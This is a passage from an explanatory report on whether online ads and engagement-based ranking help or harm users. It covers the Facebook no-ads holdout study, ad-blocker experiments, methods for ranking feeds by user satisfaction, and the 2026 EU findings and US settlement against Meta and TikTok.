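Since 2013 Facebook has run an experiment in which a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, gets no ads in their news feeds. The company assigns people to the group when they join, so they have never seen feed ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users.

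They chose this test because sales and time spent are ambiguous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that ads could make people buy more by making products easier to find, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1961, or by persuading people to buy things they don't need, as John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958.

In spring 2022 the researchers offered Facebook users in 13 countries a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to stop using the site for a month. Some of those who accepted received a real offer later, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The researchers estimated the median value of a month's access as the sum that half of users would refuse. The final sample had 53,083 people, about a quarter of them in the group without ads.

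Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median value of a month of Facebook was 31.95 dollars without ads and 31.04 dollars with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found no significant difference among heavy, light, new or long-time users.

People shown ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who weren't. They may have left to visit the advertisers' sites, or the ads may have displaced posts that would have kept them scrolling. The ads had no detectable effect on how much people valued Facebook, which is another reason not to treat time spent as a measure of benefit.

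Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the estimate precise, which it is relative to the value of Facebook as a whole. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 a month with ads to a gain of $1.25. At the time, Facebook earned an average of $3.18 a month per user worldwide, and $16.10 in the United States and Canada. The interval therefore includes a loss to the median user almost as large as Facebook's average revenue per user worldwide, but excludes a loss near the North American figure for the sample as a whole.

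The question was also about access to Facebook, which people value mostly for reasons other than ads. If a woman buys shoes through an ad and they fall apart, she will probably blame the shop and still want to see her sister's photos, so her loss might not affect her answer at all. Similarly, someone who found an excellent lamp through an ad may not credit Facebook.

Four of the seven authors work for Meta and a fifth did during the research, which they disclose. Only Meta could have provided this experiment, and outsiders cannot repeat it. Only about 4% of the people who saw the invitation entered the sample, although the researchers weighted the answers to represent all users. They also checked whether the people who disliked ads most had left Facebook because of them, which would have hidden some of the harm. They found no sign of this, and people with ads had on average been on Facebook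 slightly longer.

The experiment compared ads with no ads. It did not vary how much personal data Facebook used to choose the ads, so it provides no evidence on whether better targeting helps. In Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026), Nils Wernerfelt, one of the researchers, suggested that some of the enthusiasm for regulating online ads may be misplaced because users seem not to mind them. The lack of evidence on targeting weakens his argument, because many of the rules under discussion would restrict the data used for targeting while leaving the ads in place.

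Meta could better test whether larger models serve users better by repeating the survey. Larger models have chosen the ads since 2022, while the group without feed ads would still see none. If the newer models do serve users better, people with ads should value Facebook more, relative to people without ads, than they did in the original survey. Other changes to the ads since 2022 could also affect the comparison, and a survey of the same size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about $3 a month.

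### Shopping with ads blocked

An ad blocker is software that stops ads from appearing. If ads help people find better or cheaper products, blocking them should leave shoppers worse off. *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Consumer Behavior* (Frik, Haviland and Acquisti, 2019) reported a laboratory test of this prediction.

Researchers gave 212 people 40 minutes to search Google for products in ten categories, including headphones, a winter hat and a book. Each person then had to buy one of the ten products they had chosen, picked at random, with their own bank card. They received 25 dollars towards it whatever it cost, so they had a reason to look for good value. For a randomly selected group of participants, the researchers blocked ads in the search results and on the shops' websites.

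Blocking ads had no significant effect on the prices people paid, how long they searched, or how satisfied they were with what they bought. Frik and colleagues say the results rule out a large benefit for several of these outcomes, and in some cases even a moderate one.

These were contextual ads, which match the search or the page instead of the person's history, so the experiment didn't test behavioural targeting. The researchers also told everyone what to shop for. Someone who has to buy a winter hat will find one with or without ads, and the unblocked ads had little opportunity to prompt unplanned purchases. The researchers tested whether ads help people make a planned purchase, and found no sign that they do.

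Ads had a different effect on a search engine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a study by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang of an experiment that showed some users 17% fewer ads. The users who saw more ads were more satisfied with the search engine. An ad for a plumber is useful to somebody who has just searched for "plumber", but on Facebook it interrupts something else.

In *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024) studied ordinary browsing over four weeks. They asked a random group of people who did not use ad blockers to install one on all their devices, and a random group of ad-blocker users to uninstall theirs. The other participants carried on as before.

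People who installed an ad blocker reported fewer regrets about recent purchases and somewhat better well-being. They also became less likely to agree that online ads have benefits. Those who uninstalled an ad blocker became less satisfied with their purchases and with browsing. They may also have regretted more purchases, but the estimate was imprecise.

These results come from a small sample and a preliminary draft. Of the 445 people assigned to a group, 370 finished. In the group asked to install a blocker, 77 of 108 finished, compared with 104 of 113 in its comparison group. Several people withdrew because they did not want to install a blocker, even for more money than they had said they would accept. If the people who stayed were more inclined to like ad blockers, the results would make blockers look better than they should. Participants also knew whether they had a blocker, which could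 have influenced their answers.

Lin and colleagues included only people willing to install or give up an ad blocker for about 20 dollars or less. Some users would not give up theirs even for more than 100 dollars, and a similar number of non-users would not install one for that much. The average effect among the people included is weak evidence of the effect on those with strong preferences.

Fewer regrets could also result from fewer purchases. In an observational study by Vilma Todri, people spent less after installing ad blockers, especially on brands that were new to them. Some of the purchases they no longer made would have been mistakes, and others good discoveries. People can't regret missing a good product they never knew existed, so a survey of regrets makes ad blockers look better than they are. The lower satisfaction among people who had uninstalled a blocker is harder to explain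 this way, because it suggests that the purchases themselves were worse.

### Why the results can all be true

The experiments measured different effects of ads. Suppose, for example, that a woman buys three things in a month after seeing ads for them on Facebook. The amounts in this example are invented.

| Purchase | What she would have done without the ad | Gain or loss to her, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
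| Running shoes | Spent half an hour finding the cheapest shop | +8 in time, −7 in price |
| Kitchen gadget for 25 | Not bought it | −7, because it is worth only 18 to her |
| Lamp for 60 from a small workshop | Never heard of it | +6, because it is worth 66 to her |

Meta records three conversions, but her gains and losses add up to zero. If researchers ask, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, what she would need to be paid to leave Facebook for a month, she gives the same answer as she would without ads. If they compare the price of the shoes with the cheapest alternative, she paid too much. If they ask about regrets, she mentions the gadget, and with an ad blocker she would have had nothing to regret. If they tell her to buy running shoes, as Frik and colleagues told people to buy hats, she manages equally well with or without ads.

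A better model could change her total in either direction, because it could show her more lamps or more gadgets. Either would raise conversions. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to know what each product was worth to her and what she would have done without the ad.

### The industry's case

Advertising companies argue that targeting benefits everybody because buyers spend less time searching, small firms reach customers, and ads pay for free services. Moradi and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that platforms use data to make advertisers compete harder for each user, with the platforms keeping most of the gain. Both can be partly true, and the relative size of the two effects has to be measured.

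The Facebook experiment strongly supports funding free services with ads, but it doesn't show that the ads need detailed personal data. The median user in the experiment valued a month's access at about ten times what the company earned per user worldwide. Even if the ads cost her 3 dollars, she would be far better off with Facebook and its ads than without Facebook. Some of the value she places on access comes from not being left out while others stay, as the research on students showed.

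Estimates of how much that data is worth to websites vary widely. When Google switched off tracking cookies for a random group of users, the average website's revenue from those users fell by 52%. Moradi and colleagues also cite a study of 42 million ad impressions that found a 24% fall, and a study of one media company that found cookies raised revenue by as little as 4%.

The largest figure may greatly overstate what a general ban would cost, because advertisers can move their money. Suppose they spend 100 dollars on 100 users. If half become untrackable, advertisers might spend 67.50 dollars on the trackable half and 32.50 on the others. Each untrackable user then brings in 52% less than a trackable one, although total spending hasn't changed. An experiment on half of the users can't show whether advertisers would still spend 100 dollars if all 100 became untrackable, or would move some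 of it to television.

Restrictions on tracking have in some cases reduced the supply of videos and apps. After an American regulator required YouTube to stop tracking viewers of children's videos, channels that made such videos posted fewer of them. After the European Union's privacy law took effect, the number of new apps entering Google's store fell by 47.2%, and about a third of existing apps left, many of which had few users and had gone a long time without updates. When Apple began requiring apps to ask permission for tracking, the number of apps in its store fell at first and later rose above its earlier level. So free apps can survive without unrestricted tracking, though counting them doesn't show whether they are as good.

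An experiment by critics of the ad industry supports the industry's case that ads help small firms. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found that ads showed people smaller and less familiar shops than search did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research by Daniel Deisenroth, of Meta, with Wernerfelt and others, which found that when digital ads became less effective, American markets became more concentrated and prices rose. If so, ads can benefit even shoppers who never see them, by helping new competitors enter the market.

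However, advertising that helps one firm may not help firms as a group. Imagine two shoe shops that each make a profit of 100 dollars when neither advertises. An ad campaign costs a shop 10 dollars and takes 20 dollars of profit from the other shop.

| | Rival does not advertise | Rival advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Shop does not advertise | 100 | 80 |
| Shop advertises | 110 | 90 |

Each shop earns 10 dollars more by advertising, whatever its rival does, so both advertise and each ends up with 90 dollars instead of 100. The platform collects 20 dollars for ads that only move customers between the shops, and the shops may raise prices to cover the cost. Moradi and colleagues suggest that behavioural advertising could work like this. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on it, and point to research on search ads, where firms can try to draw customers away from their rivals. An experiment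 that gives one shop better ads would measure that shop's gain of 10 dollars but not the other shop's loss. Ads can also bring in new customers, in which case both shops could gain.

Much of the evidence on each side comes from a small group of researchers. Alessandro Acquisti is an author of the product comparisons, both ad-blocker experiments, and the review by Moradi and colleagues, which finds good economic reasons for regulation. Current and former Meta employees wrote much of the research that finds ads harmless or useful. These ties don't make the results wrong. Neither the laboratory ad-blocker experiment nor the Facebook experiment found a significant net effect of ads on its participants.

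### When the seller is a fraud

The possible losses are larger when the advertiser is dishonest. A fraudster can also afford to bid more than an honest shop. A shop that makes $15 on a $90 pair of shoes will bid at most $15 for a sale, while a fraudster who takes the $90 and sends nothing can bid almost $90.

In the auction described at the start, the honest shoe ad won with a total value of 32 dollars per 1,000 showings. Suppose a fake shoe shop bids 80 dollars and only one person in 2,000 falls for its ad. Its bid times its response rate is 40 dollars per 1,000 showings. A quality score of −6, the same as the mobile game's, lowers its total to 34 dollars, so it still wins.

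If a fraud victim's payment goes through, the log records it as an ordinary conversion. A model trained on that log learns to find more people like the victim, and a more accurate model finds them more efficiently. Platforms can counter this by removing fraudulent advertisers and giving more weight to complaints, but both measures require information beyond the conversion, and complaints may arrive weeks after the sale.

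There is some evidence that limiting tracking reduces fraud. Moradi and colleagues describe a study by Bo Bian and others, who examined complaints to American consumer agencies after Apple introduced its permission rule in 2021. Complaints about fraud fell in areas with more users of Apple devices, compared with other areas. The comparison helps rule out national changes in fraud as the cause, because those would have affected both kinds of area.

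The fall could have happened because fraudsters found it harder to pick out likely victims through ads. It could also have happened because companies collected less personal data that criminals could steal or buy, which would have little to do with ad targeting. The figures include only victims who realised they had been cheated and reported it.

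## 2023 to 2026: ranking for something other than engagement, by choice and by order

Conversion records and watch time don't show which buyers felt cheated or which viewers wished they had gone to sleep, so a platform that wants to take account of either has to rank by something besides engagement. Some companies have tried this with surveys, quality ratings and user controls. In 2026 the European Commission and the American states also put pressure on Meta and TikTok. Most of what the states obtained limits how long teenagers use an app and doesn't change what the ranking optimises for.

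### One more term in the score

The usual ranking score is a weighted sum, and its terms don't all have to be predicted actions. Carroll and colleagues note that a term can depend on the post alone, such as the chance that it breaks the platform's rules. A term could also be the chance that the user would call the post worth their time.

The holiday photo in the earlier example scored 0.114 under the weights reported for Twitter in 2023, and the provocative opinion scored 0.555. Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance that the user would call the photo worth his time, and a 10% chance that he would say the same of the opinion.

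| Weight on "worth my time" | Photo | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.114 | 0.555 |
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.755 |

The photo moves ahead at a weight of about 1.5. A company could truthfully say it uses satisfaction surveys in its ranking while giving them too little weight to change the order of most posts.

Platforms typically choose their ranking weights through A/B tests, according to Carroll and colleagues, who cite *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals* (2025), an account of lessons from industry by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. The metric a company uses in those tests therefore matters as much as the new term. If the metric is time spent over two weeks, adding a term for satisfaction will often look like a loss, and the engineers will reduce its weight.

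Retention, or whether people still use the service months later, is a better measure for this purpose. A user who feels that the feed wastes his evenings may watch more this week but delete the app a few months later. But retention detects only faults bad enough to drive people away. In the two-selves model, a user returns as long as a visit is worth anything to him. The American students kept TikTok partly because their friends had it.

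The other obstacle is a shortage of data. Carroll and colleagues say that platforms already use surveys to some extent but get few answers. They also cite a 2023 Mozilla study as evidence that people rarely use user controls, which are often ineffective when they do.

### From one answer to every video

Suppose an app shows someone 200 videos a day and asks him about one video a month. He answers for one video in 6,000, but the app has to score every video it might show him. Meta's survey model for Reels makes up for the missing answers by building on the main ranking model's predictions. The following version of the method uses invented numbers.

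The company first collects 20,000 answers from many users. For each video in the survey, it looks up what the main model had predicted before the user watched it, such as the chances that he would finish it, like it or hide it. It then trains a logistic regression with those predictions as features and the survey answer as the label. Suppose training produces

s = −1 + 1 × P(finish) + 6 × P(like) − 20 × P(hide)

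where s converts into a probability as in Google's 2013 click model.

| Video | P(finish) | P(like) | P(hide) | s | Chance he calls it worth his time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair | 50% | 10% | 1% | −0.10 | 48% |
| Street fight | 70% | 3% | 6% | −1.32 | 21% |

The main model makes its three predictions for every candidate, so the small model can score videos that no survey has covered. The small model has only four parameters, so a few thousand survey answers are enough to train it. A network with millions of parameters would overfit so few answers.

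If the main model makes the same three predictions for two videos, the small model treats them the same, even if one leaves people glad and the other ashamed. Engineers could add inputs, such as the time of day or how long the session has lasted, but each one requires more survey answers. The answers also come only from people who stop to give them. Someone in the middle of a three-hour binge is probably less likely to do that, so the survey may miss the sessions people regret most.

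### Wishes in words

A survey asks about a video the user has already seen. CTRL-Rec, the method that Carroll and colleagues propose, lets him describe in advance what he wants, for example no war films, or no political content after eight in the evening. It adds one term to the score:

score = engagement score + w × fit with the request

A large language model could judge how well each item fits a request, but a platform with billions of items would need billions of judgements for every request. Carroll and colleagues collected these judgements only in advance, as training data. They had one model write requests that MovieLens users might make, and another score how well randomly chosen films fitted them. This produced 220,000 scores for a collection of about 87,000 films, or two to three per film. They then fine-tuned two language models, one to turn a request into a list of numbers and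 the other to do the same for a film, so that multiplying the lists together approximates those scores.

Suppose each list has two numbers, which happen to track how funny and how cruel something is. A request for films that are funny but not mean becomes (0.8, −0.6). A gentle comedy at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66, while a comedy of insults at (0.9, 0.9) scores 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18. The system can compute the films' lists in advance, so each new request needs only one language-model computation, however many films there are.

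This is fast enough for the request to affect which items the system fetches. If a man has watched only football for a year, an engagement model may fetch 500 candidates that include no history documentaries, and re-ordering them won't help him if he asks for one.

Adding the two scores worked badly because their values were spread very differently. Carroll and colleagues instead ranked the films by each score and combined the ranks. In their study with real users, they gave the request a weight of 0.995. If the remaining 0.005 went to engagement, the user's history still mattered because the collection is so large. A film ranked 10th for the request and 20,000th for engagement would get a combined rank of 110 (9.95 + 100), which puts it behind a film ranked 60th and 200th, with a combined rank of 61 (59.7 + 1).

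Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films, tried the system. Each spent eight minutes using ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using those filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without, and the ease of expressing what they wanted at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. They had already seen 5% of the recommended films with requests and 15% without. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, which is not a significant difference. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the method did not reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate fall.

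Participants didn't watch any of the recommended films during those eight minutes, so the study measured how they felt about a list. Someone who asks for serious documentaries may like the recommendations but never watch them, as happened with *Lawrence of Arabia*. The language model's training data also probably included text about many of the films it scored, but it would include nothing about a video uploaded an hour ago.

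### The bedtime message that kept people up

Adding a term to a ranking score can backfire if the rest of the system keeps learning to raise engagement. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign in which a platform added a bonus to the ranking scores of clips where celebrities reminded users to go to bed. Late-night use rose, and overall use of the app rose by 2.18% in the week of the campaign.

Luo and colleagues explain this with what they call an "inaction zone", in which the system shows a user so little of something that it never gets the evidence to correct its estimate. Suppose the model predicts that a user would finish 20% of celebrity clips, when he would really finish half, and the system shows him only clips that score above 30%. He never sees a celebrity clip, so the system has no data on how many he would finish. The campaign then adds 15 points, which raises the clips' score to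 35%, and he sees them and finishes half. The model raises its estimate, and the system keeps showing him celebrity clips after the bonus ends.

The platform had changed the score for a few clips but not its target. A team that counted only how many people saw a reminder would have called the campaign a success. Luo and colleagues followed users for two months and recommend judging such interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system.

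The usual way to do that is a long holdout, in which the company withholds a change from a random group of users for months or years. This is also how Facebook can compare people with and without ads. But when the change is meant to protect people, the holdout group goes without that protection.

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) describes such a case, which Bloomberg had reported from an internal TikTok review. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The changes might not have saved him, but a group of that size is far larger than most measurements need. On a service with 100 million users, a holdout of 0.5%, the share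 Facebook used for its ads, would contain 500,000 people. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations in a survey answer, if everyone responds. Detecting rare harms requires larger groups, but if those harms are serious, withholding protection from so many people is harder to justify.

### What the European Commission wants changed

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over how they keep people watching.

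| Date and service | Requested change to the recommender | Other requested changes | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February, TikTok | Adapt it (no details given) | Switch off infinite scroll after a time; effective breaks, including at night | "Categorically false" |
| 10 July, Facebook and Instagram | Make it "less engagement-oriented" | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective breaks | The findings ignore steps already taken for teenagers |
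| 6 November, TikTok | Rely more on what users explicitly ask for; stop using viewing time; test the algorithm regularly | Controls that are easier to find and use | "Fundamentally inaccurate" |

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and said the app's tools for limiting screen time were too easy to dismiss. Daher (2026) reported in *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* that the company would contest these preliminary findings.

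The Commission made much the same complaints about Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and added that parental controls work only if parents have the skill and time to use them. In a reply carried by KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, Meta pointed to its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day. That doesn't answer the objection, because the Commission had accepted that such controls exist but doubted that enough parents could use them effectively.

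*Less engagement-oriented* is a vague instruction for an engineer. Meta could halve the weight on comments, add a survey term or stop predicting watch time, but the Commission did not say how much of any of these would be enough. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the July finding "contestable" and argued that the finding's purpose was better understood as strategic and symbolic.

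The November finding is more specific. Officials told reporters it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no earlier case anywhere. By Martin's account, they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools. They obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They did not need the algorithm, and they kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the evidence, although TikTok can inspect it.

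The officials chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as clips in which people show everything they ate in a day. One such video is harmless to most viewers, but 300 in a row may harm a girl with an eating disorder. A filter that checks videos one at a time will pass all 300, so any solution has to change the ranking. TikTok has techniques for varying the feed, but the Commission found them ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

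The Commission appears to have made no final decision on any of the three findings by early November 2026. TikTok and Meta can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If it confirms the findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion.

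### A feed without viewing time

The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* helps explain why the button stops working. According to the Commission, TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit choice to see less of something.

A made-up scoring rule shows how this could happen. Each minute a girl watches videos on a subject adds one point to that subject's score, and each tap on "not interested" subtracts ten. She has watched 30 minutes of diet videos and 12 minutes of football. One tap lowers the diet score to 20, still ahead of football. A second tap lowers it to 10, which puts football ahead. But if she then watches three more minutes of diet videos, perhaps because they upset her, diet leads again by 13 to 12.

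If TikTok stopped using viewing time, her taps would count for more, but it would lose most of what it knows about her. In an evening she might watch 100 videos, like three and reject one, which gives TikTok 100 viewing times and only four deliberate responses. A person who never presses any button would get a feed based on little more than what is popular. If TikTok compensated by giving more weight to likes and comments, it could repeat the fault of Facebook's meaningful social interactions score, which rewarded posts that started arguments.

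The request is also harder to define than it looks, because viewing time can be something the model predicts or part of the history it uses to predict other things. If TikTok stopped predicting minutes watched but still predicted whether she would finish each video, little would change. If it deleted viewing times from her history but kept each video's start time, a model could infer from two successive start times that she had spent 42 seconds on the first video. An inspector would have to test whether lingering on a video still changes which videos come next.

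Ranking by what users say they want also has limits. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets this way, the feed became less angry mainly because it left out the other political side. The argument for following stated wishes is much stronger for diet videos, because a girl who presses "not interested" has given an instruction about her own feed, and the platform doesn't have to guess what she would want on reflection.

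### Verdicts in the United States and a settlement

In the United States, the pressure came from the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for $6 million in damages over an addictive design that had contributed to a 20-year-old's declining mental health, according to Stocktonia, a California news site. In New Mexico, a jury awarded $375 million against Meta, and a separate award of $567 million to remedy the harm brought the total to $942 million. The judge there also limited minors to 90 hours of use a month, about three hours a day.

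A much larger case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of hiding the risks. Meta denied this. The two sides settled on 26 August, before the end of the trial's second week, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The main terms apply to users under 18:

| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
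| Daily limit | Two hours for Facebook and Instagram together; only a parent can lift it |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m.; only a parent can lift it |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default |
| Feed | Option of a non-personalised feed, with posts from the user's connections in order of time |
| Oversight | An independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information |

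*Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), from Alabama's attorney general, also lists compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that under the terms Meta will also set up an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. Outside researchers have mostly had to work with browser extensions, so the data could be valuable, depending on what Meta provides.

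Meta may pay much less than the $17 billion given in news reports. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the expected payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. The settlement also includes $459 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained Facebook users' data, and $75 million for the states' legal costs. Meta describes the conditional part as 30%, or about $5.3 billion, while Hunton's figures imply $4.9 billion, possibly because the two count those smaller sums differently. Even the full $17.1 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, or 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

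Reports also disagree about whether the settlement is in force. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it on the day it was filed, within hours, as NPR reported in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office announced it as subject to court approval, and some later accounts repeated this. Florida did not join and plans to go to trial, New Mexico has its own award, and lawsuits by individual families and school districts continue.

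It is too early to know what effect the settlement has had. The Massachusetts attorney general gave Meta's timetable for the teenage accounts as four to six months in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, so the timetable ends between late December 2026 and late February 2027.

### Why Meta wants its rivals to join

The two-hour limit would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps. Meta would also owe the conditional $5.3 billion, but only if YouTube and TikTok adopted a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and made matching payments. IAPP reports that each company would have to match the full amount, whereas The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that they would split it.

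A company has a reason to accept a larger bill and a tighter limit on condition that its competitors do the same, because a limit on its app alone may send users to theirs. Suppose a boy spends three hours a night on Instagram. If only Instagram limits him to two hours, he may spend the third on TikTok. Meta then loses a third of the time in which it can show him ads, TikTok gains it, and he gets no more sleep. If every app he likes has the same limit, he has much less reason to switch.

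The clauses are therefore evidence that Meta regards competition as a real obstacle to limiting use, though they don't show how large the obstacle is. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the framework's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". Meta may also expect its rivals to refuse, in which case it gives up nothing by making the promise and can blame them for the weaker limit. YouTube and TikTok would have to pay billions of dollars to trigger a clause in Meta's settlement, so they seem unlikely to agree unless they face similar lawsuits. TikTok has settled with Alabama, but Commission officials told Martin that the deal "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

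The same pressure applies to the choice of ranking target. A company that gave less weight to watch time might lose some of its users' spare time to a competitor that didn't. But a better feed, unlike a time limit, can also benefit the company by attracting people. X users spent slightly more time on the platform when Stray and colleagues replaced its ranking with their own.

### The 1.8% who took a break

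Before the trial, Meta promoted an Instagram feature called "Take a Break", which nudged teenagers to close the app. National Law Review (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, 1.8% of teenagers used it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, faced questions about it on the witness stand.

Even if the feature had halved the time of everyone who used it, average use among teenagers would have fallen by only 0.9%. A default limit that cut use by a tenth would lower the average by 8% if four in five teenagers kept it. The settlement therefore makes the daily limit and night block automatic.

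The 98.2% of teenagers who didn't use the feature were not necessarily revealing a preference against breaks. Many may never have found it, and a reminder is easy to dismiss while a video is playing. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, adults who could set their own limits cut their use without being paid to. They had joined a study of phone use, so they were probably more interested in the limits than most people. Still, their behaviour suggests that how a company offers a tool greatly affects how much people use it.

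The non-personalised feed is also optional, and the figure for "Take a Break" suggests that few may choose it. But about a quarter of the American X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were already using the chronological feed. Meta must also show teenagers prompts with clear options to switch off autoplay and personalised ranking. According to EPIC, an American privacy organisation, parents will be able to make either setting the default.

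### Less time or a different target

Most of the measures leave the ranking score alone.

| Measure | Effect on time | Effect on the ranking target |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour limit, night block, compulsory pauses | Direct limit | None |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll off | Makes stopping easier | None |
| Non-personalised feed (settlement) | Probably shorter visits | Removes it, for those who choose this feed |
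| "Less engagement-oriented" recommender (July finding) | Unknown | Changes it, by an unstated amount |
| No viewing time, more weight on explicit wishes (November finding) | Probably shorter visits | Changes it |

How much a time limit helps depends on why people stay. In the two-selves model, a user who wants ten videos but watches 29 gains 1 (10 × 3 − 29). If a limit stops him after 15 videos, he gains 15 (10 × 3 − 15). But if the platform has padded a bicycle course into 20 videos worth 1.5 each, a limit of ten videos lowers his gain from 10 to 5, because he gets only half of the course. A teenager who spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram never reaches the limit, and the feed still ranks for engagement during those 40 minutes.

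Rules that change the target can also be weak. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform could technically comply by adding a survey term with a weight of 0.01, which would change almost nothing. A rule on results, such as how many similar videos about dieting a test account receives in an hour, would be harder to satisfy without changing what children are shown.

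American courts may also limit what a state can demand. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (November 2025) challenged a Californian law's restrictions on personalised feeds. The defendant, Attorney General Rob Bonta, later negotiated the settlement, in which Meta agreed to a personalised feed that teenagers can turn off. Meta therefore accepted much weaker limits on ranking than on time.

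The settlement changes almost nothing for adults, who get no night block and no pause after 15 minutes. The Commission's findings could affect adults, because they mention vulnerable adults as well as minors, and the changes it wants to defaults and ranking are not restricted by age. The KIDS Act's rule on engagement signals covers only children.

The requested changes also concern feeds and app design, not the models that choose ads, but they could affect those models indirectly. If a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and sees 20 ads an hour, a two-hour limit would reduce her daily ads from 60 to 40. To earn the same amount from her, Meta would need 50% more from each ad, which gives it another reason to improve its predictions of what she will buy. The effect on ads would be more direct if Meta builds the single engagement model it expects to rank both posts and ads. A regulator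 that barred that model from learning from viewing time would change the selection of both.
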